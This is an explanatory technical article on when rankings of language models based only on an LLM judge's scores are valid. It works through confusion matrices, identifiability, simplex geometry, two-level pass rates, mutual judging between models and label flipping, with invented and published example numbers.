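# What LLM-judge scores alone can reveal about the ranking of language models

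## Ranking language models when only a judge's scores are known

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to questions and requests. Developers and buyers want to know which model answers best. Many tasks have no simple check because open questions can be answered well in many different wordings, and paying people to grade thousands of answers is slow and expensive. So evaluators often have another language model grade the answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, and then rank the models by average grade.

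The judge model makes mistakes, and often nobody has human scores that would reveal them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when a ranking based only on the judge's scores is valid. Such a ranking is difficult to establish partly because a test has a limited number of questions. But even with infinitely many questions, the scores would reflect both the quality of the answers and the judge's habits, and it isn't obvious that anyone can separate the two.

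### From a question to a leaderboard

An evaluator wants to rank two language models, A and B, called the *candidates*. Each candidate answers the test question "Why does ice float on water?" A third model, the *judge*, receives the question, one candidate's answer and a rubric, and returns a score. The rubric here has three *levels*: 1 for a wrong answer, 2 for a partly right one, and 3 for one that is right and complete. "Because ice is colder than water" deserves a 1. "Because ice is lighter" probably deserves a 2, and an answer explaining that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense, deserves a 3. In general, a rubric has M levels, numbered from worst to best. The judge scores both candidates on a thousand such questions, and the evaluator ranks the candidate with the higher average score first.

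The word "deserves" assumes a *true scoring function*, a rule that would give every answer its correct level. A physicist with enough patience could perhaps apply it to the ice question. The evaluator, by assumption, cannot. With it, the evaluator could work out each candidate's *true score distribution*, written π, which is the share of its answers that truly deserve each level. From π follows the *true mean*, the average true score, and this is the quantity by which the candidates ought to be ranked. What the evaluator has is the *judge score distribution*, written γ: the share of a candidate's answers to which the judge gives each level. Some invented numbers:

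| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true shares (π) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| B, true shares (π) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| A, judge's shares (γ) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| B, judge's shares (γ) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.98 |

B is the better candidate. The evaluator sees only the two lower rows, and puts A first.

The link between the upper and lower rows is the judge's *confusion matrix*, written Θ. Each of its columns belongs to one true level and holds the probabilities of the scores that the judge gives to answers of that level. This judge is harsh on partly right answers:

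| | Truly level 1 | Truly level 2 | Truly level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Judge gives 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge gives 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The judge gives A a 1 at a rate equal to the sum of the top row's entries, each weighted by A's true share at that level: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.36. The same calculation gives the rates for the other rows and candidates. In matrix notation, it is γ = Θπ. The evaluator knows γ, or can get close to it by asking more questions, but doesn't know Θ or π.

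### What ranking by the average assumes

If the judge were perfect, γ would equal π and the leaderboard would be correct. An imperfect judge can still produce a correct ranking, as long as its errors don't change the order of the averages.

The harsh judge gives wrong, partly right and right answers average scores of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.6. A candidate's leaderboard average is the average of these three numbers weighted by the proportions π, and its true mean is the average of 1, 2 and 3 with the same weights. The steps from wrong to partly right and from partly right to right are equal on the true scale, but on the harsh judge's scale the first is 0.2 and the second is 1.2. The harsh judge therefore gives B almost no credit for having few wrong answers and penalizes it heavily for having fewer right ones.

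Suppose a different judge has the columns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Its averages, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, rise in equal steps, so every candidate's judged average equals 0.8 plus 0.6 times its true mean. The judged averages are closer together than the true means, but any pair of candidates stays in the same order. A would get 2.18 and B 2.24. Yet this judge gives the correct score slightly less often than the harsh one, on 67% of A's answers against 70%, and on 58% of B's against 59%. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking can be trusted.

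A judge is sure to rank every possible pair of candidates correctly only if its average score rises by the same amount from each true level to the next. If the steps are unequal, one can always construct two candidates, like A and B, that the judge ranks in the wrong order. Some pairs may still be ranked correctly. If one candidate has at least as many answers as its rival at level 2 or above, and at least as many at level 3, then any judge whose average score rises with the true level will rank it correctly or call a tie. This guarantee does not cover A and B, because B has fewer wrong answers but also fewer complete ones.

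### What unlimited data would determine

Whether the evaluator can correct for a judge they suspect is harsh depends on what the observed data can determine. Suppose the judge has scored so many answers that γ is known exactly for every candidate. An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if only one value of it is consistent with both the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions. Otherwise, all the values consistent with both form its *identified set*.

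The harsh judge produces A's scores in the table if A's true mean is 2.30. The even-handed judge would produce the same scores, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.42, for a candidate with true shares of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, whose true mean is 2.10. An evaluator who does not know which judge did the scoring must keep both values in the identified set. For B, the corresponding true means are 2.40 and about 1.97. The same leaderboard is therefore compatible with B being ahead by 0.10 and with A being ahead by about 0.13, and more questions of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

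Ranking models doesn't always require knowing their true means. If every possibility in the identified set had put B above A, the order would be identifiable even though neither mean was.

Estimation is a separate problem that concerns how well a finite sample approximates γ. With 100 questions, the 0.08 gap between the judge's averages for A and B has a standard error of about 0.12 (treating the two sets of scores as independent), so an evaluator could not distinguish it from noise. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.012, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude with high confidence that A beats B. Vossler and colleagues object more generally that common practice accounts for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from sampling, but ignores epistemic uncertainty, which here means not knowing how good the judge is.

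### Three assumptions about the judge

Without any restriction on Θ, judge scores provide no information about the order of the candidates, because the judge could reverse its scale or grade one candidate by different standards from another. Three assumptions limit this freedom. They use Θₖ, the judge's confusion matrix on candidate k, whose entry Θₖ(ℓ, m) is the probability that the judge gives level ℓ to an answer by k whose true level is m.

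*Strong constancy* is the assumption that the judge has the same confusion matrix for every candidate (Θₖ = Θ for all k). For example, among answers that deserve a 2, the judge gives 1s, 2s and 3s at the same rates regardless of which candidate wrote them. A judge that favors long answers would violate this if A padded its partly right answers and B did not. Under strong constancy, the judge can still be right more often about one candidate than another. The harsh judge is right on 70% of A's answers and 59% of B's with the same matrix, because more of B's answers fall at the level it grades least accurately.

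*Moderate constancy* makes an exception for a judge that is also a candidate, since a model may well overrate its own answers. It assumes Θₖ = Θ for every candidate k except the judge, whose matrix for its own answers can be anything. Comparisons among the other candidates are unaffected. If the judge isn't a candidate, moderate and strong constancy are the same assumption.

The *monotonicity condition* gives the judge's scale a direction. It requires that the judge gives the lowest score less often as the true level rises:

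Θ(1, 1) > Θ(1, 2) > … > Θ(1, M).

The harsh judge meets the condition, with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and so does the even-handed judge, with 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With two levels, the condition requires only that the judge fail bad answers more often than good ones. With three, it is weaker than it looks because it restricts only the top row of the matrix. For example, a judge might score partly right answers 1 or 3 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and complete answers 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. This judge could satisfy the condition and still give partly right answers a higher average than complete ones, 2.4 against 2.0.

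Both judges in the example can satisfy strong constancy and monotonicity, so these two assumptions did not prevent the disagreement about who is ahead.

### Scores that nobody has and scores that do not exist

All of this assumes that each answer has one correct level. That seems fair for the ice question, where a correct level exists but the evaluator doesn't have it because no one has paid the physicist to provide it. The assumption is less clear when the question is whether a remark is toxic, because two careful people may disagree without either being wrong.

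Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied cases like the toxic remark in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a rater may find more than one rating of the same item reasonable. They trace it to ambiguity, where linguistic or cultural context is missing, and to vagueness, where the instructions define the property incompletely. This goes further than disagreement between people, since one person can see the case for both answers.

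Most rating tasks use forced choice, which requires raters to pick one option and hides whether they found others reasonable too. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. Suppose that 65% of raters choose "toxic" for some remark and 35% choose "not toxic". Perhaps each rater found only one option reasonable, so 65% consider "toxic" reasonable. Or perhaps 50% accepted only "toxic", 20% accepted only "not toxic", and the remaining 30% accepted both and split evenly when forced to choose, so 80% consider "toxic" reasonable. Both cases produce the same forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, in their model of how raters choose, the distribution of response sets is identifiable from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified, which means that the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings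 seem right. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions fit the forced choices. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

The algebra resembles that of the confusion matrix, in that a table of probabilities turns the response sets the evaluator wants into the forced choices the evaluator sees. But the entries in this table describe how people break ties, not errors to be corrected.

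Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a judge by its agreement with human raters. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selection by forced-choice agreement produced judges that performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. However, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to construct the human response sets, trying a range of assumptions about how often a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure this tendency in the models by asking for both kinds of rating. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on the task of rating the fluency of summaries. This is direct evidence that judges differ in how they settle borderline cases, but the size of the performance gap depends on which options the human raters would have accepted,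 which they were not asked.

An indeterminate rubric can leave the ranking of candidates unsettled even when the judge is flawless. Suppose 30% of one candidate's answers are toxic on one fair reading of the rubric but harmless on another, and the rest are clean, while 10% of a second candidate's answers are toxic on any reading. The second candidate ranks higher if the borderline answers count as toxic, and the first ranks higher if they count as harmless. The rubric doesn't specify how to count them, so someone has to decide. From here on, we assume that someone has, so every answer has exactly one true level and the evaluator's only problem is not knowing it.

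## Judges and candidates as points in a simplex

The harsh judge, the even-handed judge and many other judges can produce the same leaderboard for A and B. Vossler and colleagues use a geometric picture to work out which judges fit a given set of scores. This picture extends earlier work on medical tests that have no perfect reference test. It relies on the equation γ = Θπ and, for most of this section, on strong constancy, under which one confusion matrix applies to every candidate.

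### Drawing the scores

With two score levels, a distribution of judge scores is a pair of shares that add up to one, such as (0.3, 0.7). All such pairs lie on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With three levels, the possible distributions fill a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A candidate that receives only 1s sits at the first corner, and one that receives each score equally often sits at the center. The set of all possible distributions is called the *probability simplex*. With four levels it is a tetrahedron. With five it is four-dimensional and can't be drawn, but the algebra stays the same.

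Each column of the confusion matrix is also a distribution over the judge's scores, so it is a point in the simplex, called a *judge vertex*. Vertex m, written θₘ, represents a candidate whose answers all truly deserve level m. A perfect judge has its vertices at the corners of the simplex, while a judge whose scores don't depend on the answers has all its vertices at a single point.

### Candidates as mixtures of the vertices

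Most candidates give answers of several levels, so they land somewhere between the vertices. Written out by columns, γ = Θπ becomes

γ = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + π₃θ₃.

The candidate's point is an average of the three vertices, weighted by its true shares of wrong, partly right and complete answers. If a candidate gives only wrong and partly right answers, its point lies on the straight line between θ₁ and θ₂. Complete answers move it toward θ₃. Since the weights are never negative and add up to one, the point always lies in the triangle formed by the vertices.

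Take a judge with the vertices

- θ₁ = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05)
- θ₂ = (0.15, 0.70, 0.15)
- θ₃ = (0.05, 0.15, 0.80)

and a candidate with true shares π = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The candidate's point is γ = 0.4θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ + 0.4θ₃ = (0.37, 0.26, 0.37).

### Recovering the true shares from areas

The weights that place a point inside a triangle are its *barycentric coordinates*. For a candidate they are exactly the true shares π, so anyone who knows the vertices can read π off the picture. With three levels, the method is to join γ to the vertices, which cuts the judge's triangle into three smaller ones. Each true share is the area of the small triangle opposite the matching vertex, divided by the area of the whole:

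π₁ = area(γ, θ₂, θ₃) / area(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃),

and likewise for π₂ and π₃. To see why, look at π₁. It is zero for a candidate on the side between θ₂ and θ₃, it is one at θ₁, and in between it grows in proportion to the distance from that side. The small triangle has that side as its base and this distance as its height, so its area grows at the same rate.

In the example, the judge's triangle covers 0.4125 of the simplex. The three small triangles, opposite θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, cover 0.165, 0.0825 and 0.165. Dividing these three areas by 0.4125 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which are the true shares.

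### The true mean as a height

The picture can also show the true means as heights. If we lay the simplex flat on a table and raise each vertex of the judge's triangle to the height of its level, with θ₁ at height 1, θ₂ at 2 and θ₃ at 3, the triangle becomes a tilted plane above the table. Vossler and colleagues prove that the height of this plane directly above a candidate equals the candidate's true mean. This is because the height at γ is the average of the vertices' heights with the same weights as before, π₁ × 1 + π₂ × 2 + π₃ × 3, which is the definition of the true mean. For the candidate in the example, the height is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.0.

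A candidate ranks higher if the plane is higher above its point. All points with the same true mean lie on a straight line, and the lines for different means are parallel. One of these lines runs from θ₂ to the midpoint between θ₁ and θ₃, because the plane has height 2 at both ends. An evaluator who knew only the direction of these lines and which way the mean increases could rank every candidate without knowing any of their true means.

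### The same result as a set of weights

Suppose there are three numbers v = (v₁, v₂, v₃), one for each score the judge can give, such that the v-weighted average at each vertex equals that vertex's true level: v·θ₁ = 1, v·θ₂ = 2 and v·θ₃ = 3. In matrix form, this is Θᵀv = (1, 2, 3), or (1, …, M) for a rubric with M levels. Then for any candidate

v·γ = π₁(v·θ₁) + π₂(v·θ₂) + π₃(v·θ₃) = π₁ + 2π₂ + 3π₃,

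which is the true mean. If Θ is invertible, exactly one such v exists. For three levels, Θ is invertible when the vertices don't all lie on one line. The true shares then follow as π = Θ⁻¹γ.

The ordinary leaderboard counts a 1 as one point, a 2 as two and a 3 as three. The vector v gives the number of points that each score ought to be worth for this particular judge:

| Judge | A 1 counts | A 2 counts | A 3 counts |
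|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Example above | 0.67 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Even-handed | 0.33 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Harsh | 0 | 5 | 2.86 |

For the example candidate, 0.67 × 0.37 + 2 × 0.26 + 3.33 × 0.37 = 2.0, as expected. The first three judges have equally spaced weights, so they stretch the scale but rank candidates in the same order as the plain average.

The harsh judge's weights count a 2 for more than a 3 because this judge gives partly right answers a 2 only 40% of the time and a 1 the other 60%. The points for those answers must still average 2, and a 1 counts for nothing, so a 2 must count for 5. The weights give the right result only when averaged over many answers, so they are not corrected grades for single answers.

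An evaluator who doesn't know the judge therefore doesn't know which weights to use, so candidate A's true mean could be either 2.30 or 2.10. Uncertainty about the judge affects the ranking only through v.

When human labels can be used to estimate Θ, this inversion is practical. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction for any number of categories and tests it on a simulated judge that favors middle scores, using 200 labeled items to estimate Θ. For two levels, the correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also applies to language-model judges. Without labels, the evaluator has only the candidates' positions to work with.

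### Which judges the scores exclude

Every candidate must lie inside the judge's triangle, so a judge whose triangle leaves a candidate outside could not have produced the scores. Suppose the evaluator observes a candidate at (0.48, 0.46, 0.06). Each of the three shares is within the range that the example judge's vertices allow, but solving for the true shares gives about (0.50, 0.56, −0.06), and no candidate can have a negative share of complete answers. The point lies just outside the triangle, beyond the side between θ₁ and θ₂. Under strong constancy, this one candidate rules out the example judge.

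A perfect judge always passes this test because its triangle is the entire simplex, which contains every possible candidate. The leaderboard might therefore be right. (Strictly, a perfect judge fails the monotonicity condition, because it never gives the lowest score to level 2 or level 3, so the two rates are equal. But a judge arbitrarily close to perfect can meet the condition, as long as every candidate receives at least a few 1s.) Score distributions therefore can't show that a judge makes any mistakes, though they can show that it separates the levels at least to some degree, because a triangle that is too small won't contain all the candidates.

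How much the test excludes depends on how far apart the candidates are. Vossler and colleagues had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku judge six older models on MTBench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, with scores from 1 to 5. To draw the results they merged scores 1 and 2 into a bottom level and 4 and 5 into a top level. From their published counts, three of the candidates come out as follows:

| Candidate | Bottom | Middle | Top |
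|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Alpaca 13B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

An average can't exceed the largest of its values, so one of the judge's vertices must have a bottom share of at least 0.79, one must have a middle share of at least 0.41, and one must have a top share of at least 0.90. These must be three different vertices, because any two of these minimums add up to more than one. The three candidates therefore restrict each vertex to a different part of the simplex, though the exact limits are rough because the counts come from fewer than a hundred conversations per candidate. If the three candidates were at the three corners, the only possible triangle would be the perfect judge's.

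Candidates that lie close together constrain the triangle much less. For A and B, the same argument requires only a vertex with a bottom share of at least 0.37, one with a middle share of at least 0.28 and one with a top share of at least 0.42, and a single vertex could meet two of these conditions. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Vossler and colleagues found that the candidates clustered near the center of the simplex. Plausible triangles sampled from a statistical model varied considerably on Omni-MATH and much less on MTBench.

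### What real judges look like

The judges so far have had invented vertices. To measure real ones, researchers need human scores for the same answers. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three judges with human scores on 5,717 answers to questions about images. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash they obtained this matrix, in percent, with each column a vertex:

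| | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 | Human 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 1 | 61.7 | 38.7 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Judge gives 2 | 15.5 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge gives 3 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Judge gives 4 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| Judge gives 5 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 63.7 |

The top row falls from left to right, so this judge meets the monotonicity condition. It tends to give scores near the ends of the scale and seldom gives a 3, even to answers the human scored 3. Its average score rises by about 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 between successive human scores. Because these steps are unequal, ranking candidates by this judge's averages could put some pairs in the wrong order.

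The simplex for five levels can't be drawn on paper, but merging levels as for MTBench gives triangles. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge on a three-level scale whether a cited passage supports a sentence, so it can be included in the comparison without merging. They compared it with human assessors on 6,742 pairs. The vertices below are calculated from the two studies' published percentages and counts. Each lists the shares of the judge's scores at the bottom, middle and top levels, and some don't add up to exactly one because of rounding.

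| Judge | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Share of simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40, 0.44, 0.17 | 0.11, 0.49, 0.40 | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 | 8% |
| Phi-4 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.47 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.52 | 0.10, 0.16, 0.74 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.39, 0.12, 0.49 | 0.22, 0.08, 0.70 | 2% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.37, 0.20, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.69 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.82 | 1.5% |

These triangles are tiny. By comparison, the invented harsh judge, which was meant to be poor, covers 14% of the simplex. None of the four is a current frontier model, and a stronger judge may well span more. A small triangle causes two problems. It puts all the candidates close together, so they rule out few alternative judges. It also makes the weights v sensitive to small changes in the judge's scoring. Gemini's three vertices lie almost on a line, and its weights are about 0.3, −2.5 and 4.5. If Gemini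 moved 5% of the middle-level answers from its top score to its bottom score, the weight on a middle score would jump from −2.5 to about 2.2.

A judge that satisfies strong constancy on five levels can violate it when the true levels are merged into three. If the judge treats 4s and 5s differently, two candidates with different mixtures of 4s and 5s will have different top vertices on the merged scale. Merging only the judge's scores does not cause this problem.

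Human error also accounts for part of the judges' apparent error. Each image answer had only one human score. Thakur and colleagues had another person independently score a sample of the cases where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. In the cases that the assessors had scored from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the first assessor 31%. The measured vertices therefore depend on which people did the scoring, and GPT-4o's true triangle is probably larger than the one in the table.

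The vertices also depend on the task. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, on image captions that several people had scored. Captions that deserved a 1 received a 1 in 99.6% of cases, against 32.6% on the mixed image questions. But captions that deserved a 2 also received a 1 in 74.2% of cases, which puts the second vertex close to the first. On other tasks, the vertices shift toward the lower scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that for essays people had placed at levels 3 to 5, Gemini most often gave a score one or two levels lower. Some judges come much closer to the corners. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge's score for the structure of a proposed law was within one level of the human score on 98.5% of 135 examples. An evaluator who uses a confusion matrix from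 another task may therefore put the vertices in the wrong places, even if the judge is the same model.

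## Two scoring levels: the order can be recovered, the scores cannot

Misplaced judge vertices cause fewer problems when the rubric has only two levels. Unequal steps in a judge's average score from one level to the next can put candidates in the wrong order, but a two-level rubric has only one step. The judge therefore orders the candidates correctly as long as its average score is higher for the upper level than for the lower, even if the difference is too small. Vossler and colleagues prove this as part of their Theorem 1, which also covers models that judge one another.

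### One judge for all candidates

In this section, level 2 is a pass and level 1 is a fail. A candidate's true score distribution is then determined by its *true pass rate* π, the share of its answers that deserve a pass. The share that the judge passes is γ. A candidate's true mean is 1 + π, so ranking by π is the same as ranking by the true mean.

Two numbers describe the judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad answers it fails. It passes the remaining bad answers, so its false-pass rate is 1 − specificity. Adding up the passes it gives to good and bad answers,

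γ = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Collecting the terms in π gives

γ = (1 − specificity) + Jπ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J, the judge's *discrimination*, is one for a perfect judge and zero for a judge that guesses. Under strong constancy, the false-pass rate and J are the same for every candidate. With two levels, the monotonicity condition is that specificity exceeds 1 − sensitivity (the share of good answers the judge fails), which is equivalent to J > 0.

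The proof takes one subtraction. For two candidates C and D,

γ(C) − γ(D) = J × (π(C) − π(D)).

The false-pass rate adds the same amount to both pass rates, so it cancels when we subtract them. Since J is positive, the difference in pass rates has the same sign as the true difference, so the judge passes C more often than D exactly when C is better. Equal pass rates mean a true tie. The same comparison works for every pair, so it can sort any number of candidates. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation and describe the judge as a linear filter that preserves a true difference but scales it by J.

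Suppose the judge passes 62% of C's answers and 50% of D's. The evaluator doesn't know the judge's error rates, so several judges are possible:

| Sensitivity | False-pass rate | J | C's true rate | D's true rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the second row, subtracting the false-pass rate from 0.62 and dividing by J gives C's true rate, (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.60. The levels and the gap change from row to row, but C is ahead in every row.

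With two scoring levels, the simplex is a line segment. C and D are two points on it, and the judge's vertices are two more points, one on each side of the pair. Moving the vertices changes how far C and D lie from each vertex, but not the order of C and D. That order could reverse only if the vertices were swapped, which monotonicity rules out.

### What the pass rates leave open

The true pass rates can't be recovered from the scores, but the scores limit them. Every judged pass rate lies between the judge's false-pass rate and its sensitivity, so for C and D the false-pass rate is at most 0.50 and the sensitivity is at least 0.62. Within these limits, C's true rate could be anything from 0.24 to 1, and D's anything from 0 to about 0.81. The true gap could be anything from 0.12 to 1. It can't be smaller than the judged gap because J is at most 1, so an imperfect judge with constant errors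 makes candidates look more alike than they are.

A leaderboard percentage can't be converted to a model's true accuracy without the judge's error rates, which the scores don't contain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, whose pass rate is γ = 0.3 + 0.6π, where π is the model's true accuracy. This pass rate reaches its maximum of 90% only when every answer is good. A judge that passes all good answers and half of the bad ones would also pass 90% of answers from a model whose true accuracy is only 80%.

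Vossler and colleagues mention one exception in a footnote. If the judge passes every answer from one candidate and fails every answer from another, its sensitivity must be 1 and its false-pass rate 0. The judge is then perfect, so its pass rates are the true ones.

Adding judges does not make the scores recoverable from the judges' separate pass rates. Four judges who each score the same four candidates produce sixteen pass rates, but these do not determine even the twelve unknowns, which are four true pass rates and two error rates per judge. If we replace every candidate's π by a + bπ, with b positive, divide each judge's J by b, and then subtract a times the new J from its false-pass rate, all sixteen pass rates stay the same. As long as the new rates stay between zero and one, the evaluator cannot tell the old values from the new ones, however many judges there are.

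What survives this replacement is any quantity that does not depend on a or b, and *ratios of gaps* are of this kind. For three candidates C, D and E,

(γ(E) − γ(D)) / (γ(C) − γ(D)) = (π(E) − π(D)) / (π(C) − π(D)),

because J appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If the judge passes 56% of E's answers, E is exactly halfway between D and C in true quality. With the judge in the second row of the table, E's true rate is 0.51, halfway between 0.43 and 0.60. With the judge in the third row it is 0.65, halfway between 0.50 and 0.80. The evaluator can therefore learn that E closes half of the distance to C without learning how large the distance is. It is like reading a thermometer with evenly spaced marks but no numbers.

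A similar limit holds when judges compare two answers at a time instead of scoring them one by one. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) assumes that each candidate has a quality score and each judge has a positive discrimination parameter. Its identifiability theorem fixes the quality scores up to a common shift and the judges' discriminations up to a common scale. The evaluator again learns about relative positions and must assume that the judges tend to prefer better answers.

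If the same two error rates apply to every candidate, correcting the scores with human labels changes their values but not their order. The order can change only if the estimated error rates differ between candidates, as they did on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared Gemini 3 Flash's scores for six models with the human votes there, using 100 random splits of the data. The uncorrected scores never put the models in the same order as the votes, while the corrected scores did so in 37 splits.

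### Models that judge one another

Evaluators often use the same models as judges and as candidates. Moderate constancy doesn't cover a model's scores for itself, so if models P and Q are both judges and candidates, each one's only usable score comes from the other. The judges may differ in strictness, so the evaluator can't simply compare these scores.

The second part of Theorem 1 states that, with two scoring levels, two judges and four candidates are enough to recover the order if both judges satisfy moderate constancy and monotonicity. The published proof has some index errors, including a ratio whose numerator subtracts a term from itself, but the argument is sound and can be rebuilt in a few lines.

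Let R and S be two candidates that judge nobody. Write γⱼ(k) for the rate at which judge j passes candidate k, and write fⱼ and Jⱼ for the judge's false-pass rate and discrimination. For every candidate except the judge itself,

γⱼ(k) = fⱼ + Jⱼπ(k).

Both judges score R and S, so R and S can serve as a ruler. Put R at 0 and S at 1, and measure where judge j places candidate k:

(γⱼ(k) − γⱼ(R)) / (γⱼ(S) − γⱼ(R)) = (π(k) − π(R)) / (π(S) − π(R)).

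fⱼ and Jⱼ cancel, so the right-hand side is the same whichever judge did the scoring. The evaluator can use judge Q to place P on the ruler, judge P to place Q, and either judge to place any other candidate. Both judges pass the better of R and S more often, so the evaluator can tell which one it is and label it S. A higher position on the ruler then means a better candidate.

Take true pass rates of 0.70 for P, 0.50 for Q, 0.40 for R and 0.60 for S. Model P is a lenient judge with a false-pass rate of 0.4, Q is a strict one with a false-pass rate of 0.1, and both have J = 0.5. Leaving out the scores they give themselves, the evaluator sees this:

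| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by judge P | – | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Passed by judge Q | 0.45 | – | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Position on the ruler | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The averages put Q first and P last, level with R, but P's average is low only because its single outside judge is the strict one. On the ruler, Q lies at (0.65 − 0.60) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.5 and P at (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.40 − 0.30) = 1.5, which gives the true order P, S, Q, R. Removing self-scores from an average is therefore not enough to recover the order when the judges differ in strictness.

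Even if all four models judge one another, the evaluator can still use R and S as the ruler for P and Q, because neither P nor Q scores itself when it scores R and S. In their experiments, Vossler and colleagues were more cautious than moderate constancy requires. They excluded a judge's scores for its whole model family, so Claude 3.5 Haiku did not judge Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under that rule, the two models in the ruler must come from outside both judges' families.

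Recovering the ranking also requires two candidates of different quality. If R and S are equally good, each judge gives them equal pass rates, so the gap between them cannot serve as a ruler. The theorem as stated does not exclude this case, but the ranking may then not be identifiable. Suppose P passes 50% of the answers from R and from S and 60% of those from Q, while Q passes 50% of the answers from R and from S and 70% of those from P. P and Q are both better than the tied pair, but either could be the best. If R and S have true rates of 0.40 and both judges have J = 0.5, then P is at 0.80 and Q at 0.60. If P's J as a judge is 0.2 instead, Q is at 0.90 and ranks above P.

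The order of P and Q would still be clear if one were better than the tied pair, R and S, and the other worse. Otherwise, the evaluator needs another candidate whose quality differs from the tied pair's. The same problem arises with two judges and only one other candidate, which is why the theorem requires four candidates. In practice, R and S should also differ substantially in quality, because dividing by a small difference magnifies sampling error. In the example, an error of 0.02 in P's pass rate would move P by 0.2 on the ruler.

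### Judges at or below chance

An evaluator can't tell from pass rates alone that J is positive. A judge with sensitivity 0.2 and a false-pass rate of 0.9 has J = −0.7, and it would pass 62% of C's answers and 50% of D's if their true rates were 0.40 and 0.57. These are the same scores as before, but now D is better. In general, the scores stay the same if the judge's sensitivity and false-pass rate are swapped and every candidate's π is replaced with 1 − π, which is known as *label flipping*. To rule it out, the evaluator needs some outside reason to believe that the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones.

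Label flipping also occurs in practice. Vossler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to judge scores on MMLU Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, without requiring monotonicity. In the fitted model, the judge marked 83.9% of wrong answers as correct but only 63.3% of right ones. The resulting ranking was nearly reversed, and its rank correlation with the true ranking was −0.886. The fitting procedure had worked properly, but the scores supported this solution as well as the right one. A version that required monotonicity reached a correlation of 0.940 on the same benchmark.

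For most tasks, it seems safe to assume that a capable judge does better than chance. The assumption is riskier when nearly all the answers are good, because the few bad ones may be those that look convincing. Suppose 95% of answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 95% of the bad ones. It is right about 86% of the time, yet J is −0.05 and it ranks every pair of models in the wrong order. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a better check than accuracy here because it falls below one half exactly when J is negative.

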